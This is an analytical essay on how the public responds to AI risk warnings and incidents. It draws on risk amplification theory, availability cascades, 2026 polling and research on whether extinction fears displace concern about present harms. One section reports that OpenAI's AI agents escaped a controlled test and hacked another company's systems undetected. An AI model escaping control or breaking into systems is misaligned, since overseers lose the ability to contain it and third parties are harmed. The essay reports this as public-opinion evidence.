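Trippenbach and colleagues explain the lack of public mobilisation differently. They argue that warnings of extinction remind people of their own deaths, and that people defend themselves by dismissing the message. They base this on terror management theory, according to which people cope with the fear of death by holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and worldview.

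In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something less upsetting, such as watching television. In a 1994 study by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, American students did this and then read one essay praising the United States and another criticising it. Those who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the author who praised their country. By 2010, there had been 277 experiments of this general kind, and a review by Brian Burke and colleagues found a moderate average effect.

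The Many Labs 4 project then tried to reproduce the 1994 result with 1,550 people in 17 laboratories, some of which followed advice from the original researchers. It found no effect, with or without that advice. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and that when they excluded these, an effect appeared in the laboratories that had followed the advice. Even if they are right, an effect this sensitive to experimental details is not a safe basis for predicting how millions of people will respond to a news story.

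The theory doesn't clearly predict that people would reject a warning about AI, either. If thinking about death makes people cling to what they already believe, someone who distrusts technology companies should become more receptive to the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It reminded its audience of death for two hours, yet they credit it with changing public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because many people at the time had lived through the Second World War and could relate the film to their own experience. But if a personal connection is enough to make such a message work, the reminder of death cannot be what makes it fail.

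The two tests on AI did not find general rejection. In Hou and colleagues' study, people became more negative about AI after reading about catastrophe, and hardly anyone in Soares's Harvard audience lowered their estimate after an hour on human extinction. But that audience had chosen to come, so its responses are weak evidence about people who would rather not think about the subject.

Frightening messages can still backfire with people who doubt the danger. In the experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, arousing negative emotions about climate change increased the proportion of people willing to share information by 12 percentage points, more than any other method tested. But it appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

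## How incidents and warnings change public fear

An accident can frighten people whom no warning would persuade, partly because it gives them an example to remember. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it, demonstrated it in 1973 by playing people recorded lists of names. A typical list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

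People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This shortcut usually works, because common things are easy to remember, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) note in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much media coverage each one gets. An AI catastrophe has no past examples, so people who rely on this shortcut will tend to underestimate the risk.

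### Three Mile Island

Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. They argued that media, institutions and conversation enlarge or shrink the public response to an event, a process they called social amplification. Their main example was a nuclear accident.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone.

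Amplification begins when journalists, officials and campaigners choose which facts to pass on and which to stress. During the Three Mile Island accident, the media reported that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. Engineers later concluded that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion, but by then people near the plant and around the world had heard the report. The amount of coverage can also increase fear, whatever the stories contain, because it keeps attention on one risk and reminds people of earlier failures. Conversation may also increase fear. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retellings described a greater risk than the original.

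Kasperson and colleagues call how much an event seems to reveal about dangers still to come its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone knows how trains fail. A small reactor accident can cause more alarm because it can suggest that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

People can reasonably infer from a single accident that a technology is riskier than its designers estimated. Suppose a nuclear plant's designers expected one accident in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, while their critics expected one in every 1,000. If the country's reactors had run for a combined 500 years, the chance of at least one accident would be about 2.5% on the designers' estimate and 39% on the critics'. An accident would be about 16 times as likely if the critics were right, so it would be evidence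 for their estimate even if it hurt nobody.

Finally, the effects spread far beyond the direct harm. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that it may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering. Some of the response may have added to the physical danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and these are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

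The word "amplification" seems to imply that the public exaggerated a small risk. Kasperson and colleagues reject this, arguing that there is no "true" risk to compare with a socially distorted one. That goes too far, because reactors melt down at some rate regardless of what people believe. But they are right that counting deaths would have missed most of the accident's harm and much of what people learned from it.

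A bigger problem is that the framework can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If fear grows, society has amplified the risk, and if it doesn't, society has attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they did not yet have a full theory and could not say whether one would predict public reactions. A study of 128 hazard events, also titled *Social amplification of risk*, concluded that social processes substantially shape the size and nature of an event's impacts. This is good evidence that these processes matter, but it doesn't help forecast which AI incident will alarm the public as Three Mile Island did.

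### Harms that draw little notice

Attenuation is the opposite of what happened at Three Mile Island. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and the cancer-causing mould toxins sometimes found in peanut butter. These hazards harm people one at a time, in familiar settings, so they rarely give journalists anything new to report. People need some attenuation because nobody could get through the day worrying about every danger, but it can also leave them unprotected.

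AI-enabled fraud seems to fit this pattern. The FBI recorded $893 million in losses from it for 2025, or about $40,000 per complaint. A single theft of $893 million would have made national news, but few $40,000 losses do, even though a loss of that size can ruin a family.

Warnings about a risk can be weakened before they reach the public. In 1984 Americans were anxious about chemicals in their food and water, so the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts into the air. As a result, the press and the public heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not the risk from air. AI companies have a similar influence over what people hear, because they run many of the tests on their own systems and decide which results to publish.

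### Availability cascades

Fear can also grow because people take cues from one another. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a self-reinforcing process called an availability cascade, which usually starts with a striking event. As people repeat a belief, it comes to mind more easily and so seems more plausible to the next person.

One motive is to learn from others. Suppose people decide in turn whether a chatbot is dangerous. Each has some private evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what everyone before them decided. They weigh all the evidence equally and follow their own if it is a tie. Once two more people have said "dangerous" than "safe", the next person should say "dangerous" even if her own evidence suggests otherwise, and so should everybody after her. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer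 is

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 16%

If 100 people had instead voted without seeing one another's answers, the majority would almost certainly have been right. Kuran and Sunstein point out that it is not irrational to follow others when one knows little. But the hundredth person to agree adds no new evidence, though she may appear to. The same process can produce false reassurance. An office worker who sees all her colleagues pasting confidential documents into a chatbot may assume that somebody has checked that it is safe.

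The other motive is to win approval or avoid criticism, which can lead people to publicly endorse beliefs they privately doubt. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who try to start cascades that serve their aims. Environmental groups publicise disasters, and companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein consider the alarm over Alar, a chemical used on apples, a costly error, though others still defend it. They also say that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-neglected problems. A fear that spread through a cascade may therefore still be justified.

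### The events of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that public searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose during news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose parents sued OpenAI that month.

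Trippenbach and colleagues think the story had this effect because it gave people a vivid example and any parent could imagine losing a child. They acknowledge that such a story can make these deaths seem more common than they are. The timing supports their explanation, but in the same week technology investors announced a political fund of over $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, which could also have led people to look up AI regulation. There was also no comparable rise in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The later case may have felt closer because many more families used ChatGPT, or it may have made the earlier death look like part of a pattern.

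In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. According to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), neither company knew at first. The incident had high signal value for the same reason Three Mile Island did. Regardless of the damage it did, it was evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its agents without noticing.

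The warnings followed in September. A researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly quit over concerns that AI could wipe out humanity. Kasperson and colleagues had listed resignations "in conscience" among events with potentially high signal value, because people may infer that managers are hiding risks and cannot be trusted. The researcher's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies called for slower development and greater oversight. President Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

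Hubinger's exact percentage may have mattered less to the public than the outcome he described. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people who read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to eliminate the risk when it was ten times as high. If people react to AI in the same way, a 1% forecast might have frightened them about as much as a 10% one.

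In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This explanation lowers the attacks' signal value because it presents them as a familiar problem with a known remedy. They may still do more total damage than the OpenAI incident did.

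### Did opinion move?

September's warnings certainly reached people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, because that requires the same question before and after. These are some of the available comparisons:

| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 |
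|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Reuters/Ipsos result was the highest since the series began in March, but the rise from August is within sampling error. The September poll of 1,277 people had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was the same, the margin for the difference between the two polls is

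√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could have been anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Each poll would have needed roughly 2,000 people for a three-point change to be distinguishable from chance. Half the respondents in September gave no opinion either way, so a larger shift was possible.

Even a real increase would have several possible causes. Lange mentions that data centre noise was angering neighbours before the midterm elections. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that in June, well before the September warnings, 53% feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. OpenAI disclosed its incident over the summer, so the August figure may already include some of the public reaction.

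Quinnipiac's result hardly changed, but its question was about daily life rather than extinction.

The figures for liberals and conservatives come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but it happened over three years, so one month's warnings can't account for it. Trump also returned to office during that period and backed fast AI development, which may have made liberals more suspicious of AI and conservatives less so. The rise may also reflect what Kuran and Sunstein call a local cascade, in which a belief spreads within one political group but not beyond it.

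Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves out polls that rely on panels anyone can join, because their samples can be badly biased. YouGov uses such a panel, though it weights the results to match the population. If the bias stays about the same from one poll to the next, it distorts a trend less than a single figure.

The parties seem to differ more over AI's most serious risks than over AI in general. In Pew's June survey, Roser notes, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap may have widened because of the warnings and Trump's response to them, or it may only look wider because the surveys asked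 different questions.

ABC News reports that in October 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest share for any danger it describes. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The availability heuristic would explain the gap, since AI agents had recently broken into a company's systems and human extinction has no precedent. But people who carefully weighed the probabilities would also have rated hacking higher. To separate the two explanations, the pollsters would have needed to ask about hacking before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

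On this evidence, neither the summer's incident nor September's warnings clearly changed Americans' overall opinion of AI within a few weeks. They may have affected narrower opinions that nobody had measured beforehand. For example, 55% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos in September that slowing AI development would be good, but without an earlier figure we can't tell how many already thought so.

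### Trust in those who warn

People's reactions to an incident also depend on whether they trust those in charge. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) describes a study in which Slovic asked students to rate how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear plant would change their trust in its management. Bad news generally reduced trust much more than good news increased it. The main exception was an item in which local citizens and environmentalists gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

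Trust is easier to destroy than to create, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle. This makes some sense, because one cover-up proves that managers are willing to deceive the public, while a year without a known cover-up proves very little. Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust.

Later research found the same imbalance but qualified it. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news had more effect. They also considered what people already believed. Someone who dislikes modified food may find bad news about it more convincing simply because it fits their existing view. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), two surveys on nuclear power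 and the food supply showed that both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. A company that people already trust may therefore survive a scandal better than the asymmetry principle alone would suggest.

AI companies have little public trust to protect them. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people aren't fans of the AI giants. Another incident can hardly lower the trust of people who have none, but it could make their trust harder to win back. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

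Distrust makes warnings from the industry hard to interpret. They can seem credible because a company that calls its product dangerous invites regulation and may frighten away customers. They can also seem like marketing, because a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity sounds like a good investment, and established companies may find strict rules easier to afford than smaller rivals do. Both interpretations can be correct, since an executive can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from saying so.

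A warning is good evidence of danger only if people would be much less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious threat. She believes an AI company would issue a warning 80% of the time if the threat were serious, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings bring publicity. Hearing one should raise her estimate only to 25%. Now suppose she believes a particular researcher would resign in protest 5% of the time if the threat were serious, and 0.5% of the time if it were not, because resigning costs him his salary. If he does resign, her estimate should rise to about 71%.

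That calculation works for a researcher she picked in advance, but the public hears only about those who resign. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.5% chance of resigning when there was no serious threat, the chance of at least one resignation would be over 99%. About five would resign on average, compared with about 50 if the threat were serious. People would need to know how many researchers resigned and how many stayed to distinguish the two situations, and they can't get either number from coverage of one dramatic departure.

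Many Americans seem to have accepted the warnings' main recommendation without trusting the companies behind it. These views are compatible because a person who thinks AI executives are reckless or dishonest has her own reasons to want them to slow down. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

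## Whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about present harms

Some critics think warnings about an AI catastrophe do damage even if they persuade nobody, because they take attention from people AI is already hurting. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender and others told the BBC in May 2026 that talk of a threat to humanity distracts from the environmental destruction and exploited labour behind AI products.

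Displacement occurs when growing attention to one risk reduces attention to another. A harm that gets little attention has not necessarily been displaced, since the public may have ignored it long before anyone mentioned extinction. "Attention" is too broad a term, because it could mean public concern, news coverage, money or legislators' time. A committee's time is limited, so a hearing on extinction can take the place of one on fraud even when people worry about both.

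### The claim and its mirror image

Bender and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, make this claim in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care as present harms. They argue that AI companies publish bad research on imaginary scenarios, which misdirects regulators. Their main example is from the summer of 2023, when executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments that Bender and Hanna call toothless.

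The journal *Nature* had taken the same side in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its argument that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

The claim is strongest without the accusation of bad faith. Suppose a legislature has time for one AI bill a year. Extinction makes better headlines than a program that wrongly rejects tenants, so legislators take up a bill about future systems. Companies readily accept it because it doesn't affect the products they already sell. The rejected tenants get no help, even if every executive is sincere and the danger of extinction is real.

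Hanna and Bender also say that the danger is imaginary, partly because they thought language models could not reason, a claim that has not held up. But even if the danger were imaginary, that would not show that worry about it displaces attention to other harms, and worry about a real danger could displace attention too. The commitments Biden obtained in 2023 would show displacement only if he would otherwise have obtained something stronger on discrimination or wage theft.

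The philosopher Huw Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could wipe out humanity. He says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be as sure as its dismissal required. This is a good argument against ignoring catastrophic risk, but it doesn't help the legislature that has time for only one bill. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, and thinks this is a reason for people who study immediate risks to work with those who study long-term ones.

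The reverse claim is that vivid present harms keep catastrophic risk off the agenda. A senator might meet the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot, pass a law on chatbots for children, and feel that she has dealt with AI. Both claims could be true at once, for instance if most headlines were about extinction but most hearings were about children's safety.

### What people thought after reading about extinction

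In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about catastrophe displaces public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

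One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories to read like *The New York Times*.

Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked about "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect this question mixed up two things, so the later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

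The third study used all three measures. Participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones on capability and likelihood. They rated the two about equally on impact, though a ten-point scale left little room to rate extinction far above biased software.

Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These are the effects on how they rated immediate harms:

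| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (P = 0.051) |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

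The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect on anything, about three of 69 tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Six of the seven effects are positive, so if anything, reading about extinction made immediate harms seem slightly worse. The exception is the second study's drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The displacement claim would predict such a drop, perhaps because losing a job seems less serious just after reading about extinction. But the larger third study did not replicate it. That study's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. The second study's result may have been due to chance, its British participants, or differences in how the two studies presented the questions.

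The experiments are fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss bias or job loss. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

These results are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage. Participants saw one set of headlines and answered questions straight away. The researchers also compared reading about extinction with reading nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. More importantly, they asked everybody about immediate harms. If displacement works by keeping a subject from coming up, a questionnaire that brings it up will not detect the effect.

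### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The finite pool of worry is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. If true, it would give the displacement claim a psychological basis. Researchers could test it during the COVID-19 pandemic because a huge new worry arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to people's existing worries.

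Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used surveys, news stories and Twitter posts to track attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. This result went against an idea that one of them, Elke Weber, had helped to popularise and had an interest in defending.

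*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports on surveys of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. The surveys found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Other studies, however, found that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. A review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, cites these studies and calls the evidence mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains that worry about one risk can also spread to others, because a crisis can make people more alert to danger in general. The same paper points out that people under acute threat may deliberately put a slower danger aside for a while. In a survey,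 this sensible choice would look like an exhausted pool of worry.

Worry seems more likely to spread from one AI risk to another than from a virus to the climate. AI risks come from the same technology and often the same companies, so a person who learns that a company lost control of its AI agents has a reason to trust its hiring software less. The small positive effects in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments fit this explanation.

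The evidence on concern is mostly against displacement, but it mainly covers one direction. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on whether extinction risk distracts people from immediate harms, which doesn't establish whether immediate harms distract them from extinction risk. The same data could show this, because the second group read only about immediate harms and their concern about extinction could be checked for a drop.

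The pandemic results are a reason to take the displacement claim more seriously for attention than for worry, but they don't show which subjects lose attention. When AI extinction is in the news, readers may spend less time on football or climate change and just as much on AI fraud.

### Which messages people find most compelling

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last.

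This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. It avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that respondents call everything important. A simple score for each message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores across all the messages sum to zero and show only how the messages compare with each other. Some would score below zero even if all 18 were persuasive. The test therefore shows that people found the messages about jobs more compelling than those about extinction, but not that the messages about extinction failed. It also can't show that the themes compete for attention outside the survey, because the survey required people to choose between them.

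Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences in who saw which message are a minor problem. Having only three messages per theme is a bigger one. One mental health message, in which a person says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the result for the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. The result for extinction might also have been higher or lower with three different messages.

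Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to risks that are concrete and immediate. Their ranking only partly supports this. Inequality and mental health are present harms, yet they ranked below weapons of mass destruction, which most people know only from the news. Perhaps jobs and children ranked high because nearly everyone cares about them regardless of AI.

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously but advise campaigners to talk about something else, which is not what their interest would suggest. They hope that public demand for action on jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. But worry about present harms could instead displace worry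 about catastrophe. Voters who demand action on jobs may get retraining schemes, which would do nothing to keep an AI system under control.

Survey respondents judged which messages would make people act, but none had to sign a petition or call a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message may therefore not be the one that gets people to act. The survey also took place before OpenAI's agents escaped and the warnings of September 2026. A message about losing control of AI might do better now that there is an incident to mention.

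### News coverage

A newspaper has limited space, but AI's share of it can grow. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that mentioned both AI and some kind of risk. Their share of all articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, climbing especially steeply after 2022.

With growth like that, a harm can get more coverage even as its share of AI coverage falls. If, hypothetically, discrimination had featured in half of these articles in 2016 and a quarter in 2025, its share of the whole newspaper would still have risen roughly twelvefold, from about 0.16% to 1.9%. So a critic can't prove displacement by showing that extinction takes up a larger share of the conversation about AI than it used to.

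Shen's count probably exaggerates coverage of AI's dangers, because an article needed only one word from a list about AI and one from a list about risk to be counted. When Shen sorted the articles into topics and compared these with a standard list of AI risks, no topic matched discrimination or AI system safety, the category that includes loss of control. The newspaper may still have covered both, because the method matched broad topics by their vocabulary and could easily miss a subject that came up in scattered articles. One of the headlines Shen quotes is about human extinction. But Shen's results give no support to the idea that extinction dominated the coverage.

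Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
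| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,200 articles, over a period that included the extinction statement of 2023. If all of them had replaced articles about other harms, they would have reduced coverage of those harms by about 7%. The actual reduction was probably much smaller, since some of these articles would otherwise have been about something other than AI, and some also discussed present harms.

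The percentages are rough. In a check of 1,060 harm summaries, the model put 14.6% in a clearly wrong category. The researchers also had to leave out most paywalled articles, and a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. If extinction got most of the front-page coverage, that coverage could have had more influence than 7% suggests.

Categories can also hide what the coverage was about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from outlets rated as right-biased and 24.9% of those from outlets rated as left-biased. But the right-biased outlets complained, for example, that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-biased ones covered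 mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. Hanna and Bender would hardly count stories like the Gemini one as attention to the harms on their list.

Coverage of extinction is therefore unlikely to have displaced much reporting on present harms before late 2024. Search data are consistent with this, since Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the publicity about extinction in spring 2023 than in the months before it. The reverse claim, that present harms displaced coverage of extinction, has not been tested. Extinction got little coverage, but to show that present harms were the reason, researchers would need to find that coverage of extinction fell when stories such as Adam Raine's death broke.

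### Money

Some groups that work on AI's present harms received more foundation money after the extinction statement of May 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford also gave Hanna's institute $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

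These grants are too few to support firm conclusions. Foundations can take months to decide, so some of the money may reflect priorities from before the statement. If nobody had talked about extinction, the groups might have received even more, or they might have received less if the publicity made AI seem urgent to donors. The grants also date from 2023, so they can't show how donors reacted to the events of 2026.

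Whether funding for work on catastrophic AI risks takes money from work on present harms depends on the funder. A donor who worries mainly about human extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics or nuclear war, rather than on biased hiring software. Displacement is more likely at a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research. There is no sign of it in private grants so far, but the evidence is limited.

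### Legislative time

Displacement is most plausible for legislators' time, because a legislature can't easily make more of it. The clearest example is an international one, the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered harms to democracy, human rights and fairness.

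The organisers justified this by saying that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with bias, misinformation and job loss, whereas the risks on their agenda needed a new forum. This division of work is sensible if those other bodies do their part, but a person denied a mortgage by a biased algorithm would want to know which of them was handling the problem.

Present harms stayed on the agenda in Washington. Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the same week as the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. However, introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, and most bills never become law.

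*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two were about specific present concerns, the future of journalism and election deepfakes. Three had general titles about rules, principles and legislation, and the last featured testimony from industry insiders. No title mentioned extinction or loss of control, though witnesses could have discussed either at length under a title like "Rules for Artificial Intelligence".

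Catastrophic risk also received attention. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a bipartisan group of four senators, including Chuck Schumer, that wanted an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence was and how great its risks would be. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people at most mental work. Asking for an assessment is a modest step, but it contradicts the strongest form of the mirror claim, that worry about present harms shuts out worry about catastrophe.

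The titles of six hearings can't show how senators divided their 15 hours. Someone could use the transcripts to count the minutes spent on each kind of harm, then repeat the count for later years. If time on discrimination fell as time on extinction rose, while the total stayed about the same, that would be much better evidence of displacement than either side has produced. The Bletchley Park summit shows that catastrophic risk can take up most of a short agenda, but without such a count it remains unclear whether the same has happened in Congress.

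## Public and expert priorities compared and when a difference is an error

Counting the minutes senators spend on each of AI's harms would not show how they ought to divide their time. Anyone who says that fear has distorted their priorities needs a benchmark, a ranking that senators would have followed without the distortion. That benchmark could be based on the size of each expected loss, the ranking that experts give, or the judgement the public would reach if people knew the facts and had time to think. These benchmarks can produce different rankings, so a priority may be an error by one and sensible by another.

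### Expected loss

Suppose harm A is a kind of AI fraud that costs a million people $200 each every year, or $200 million in total. Harm B is an AI accident that would cost $100 billion, and its chance of happening in any year is p. The expected yearly loss from B is p × $100 billion, which exceeds the loss from A when

p > $200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.2%

| Yearly chance of B | Expected yearly loss from B | Compared with A |
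|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $1 million | 1/200 as large |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Half as large |
| 0.2% | $200 million | Equal |
| 1% | $1 billion | 5 times as large |
| 2% | $2 billion | 10 times as large |

Investigators can estimate A by asking people whether they have lost money. Nobody can measure p this way. Ruling out a yearly accident chance of 0.2% or more with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without an accident, but AI systems change within months. Two people can therefore agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether A or B ranks higher.

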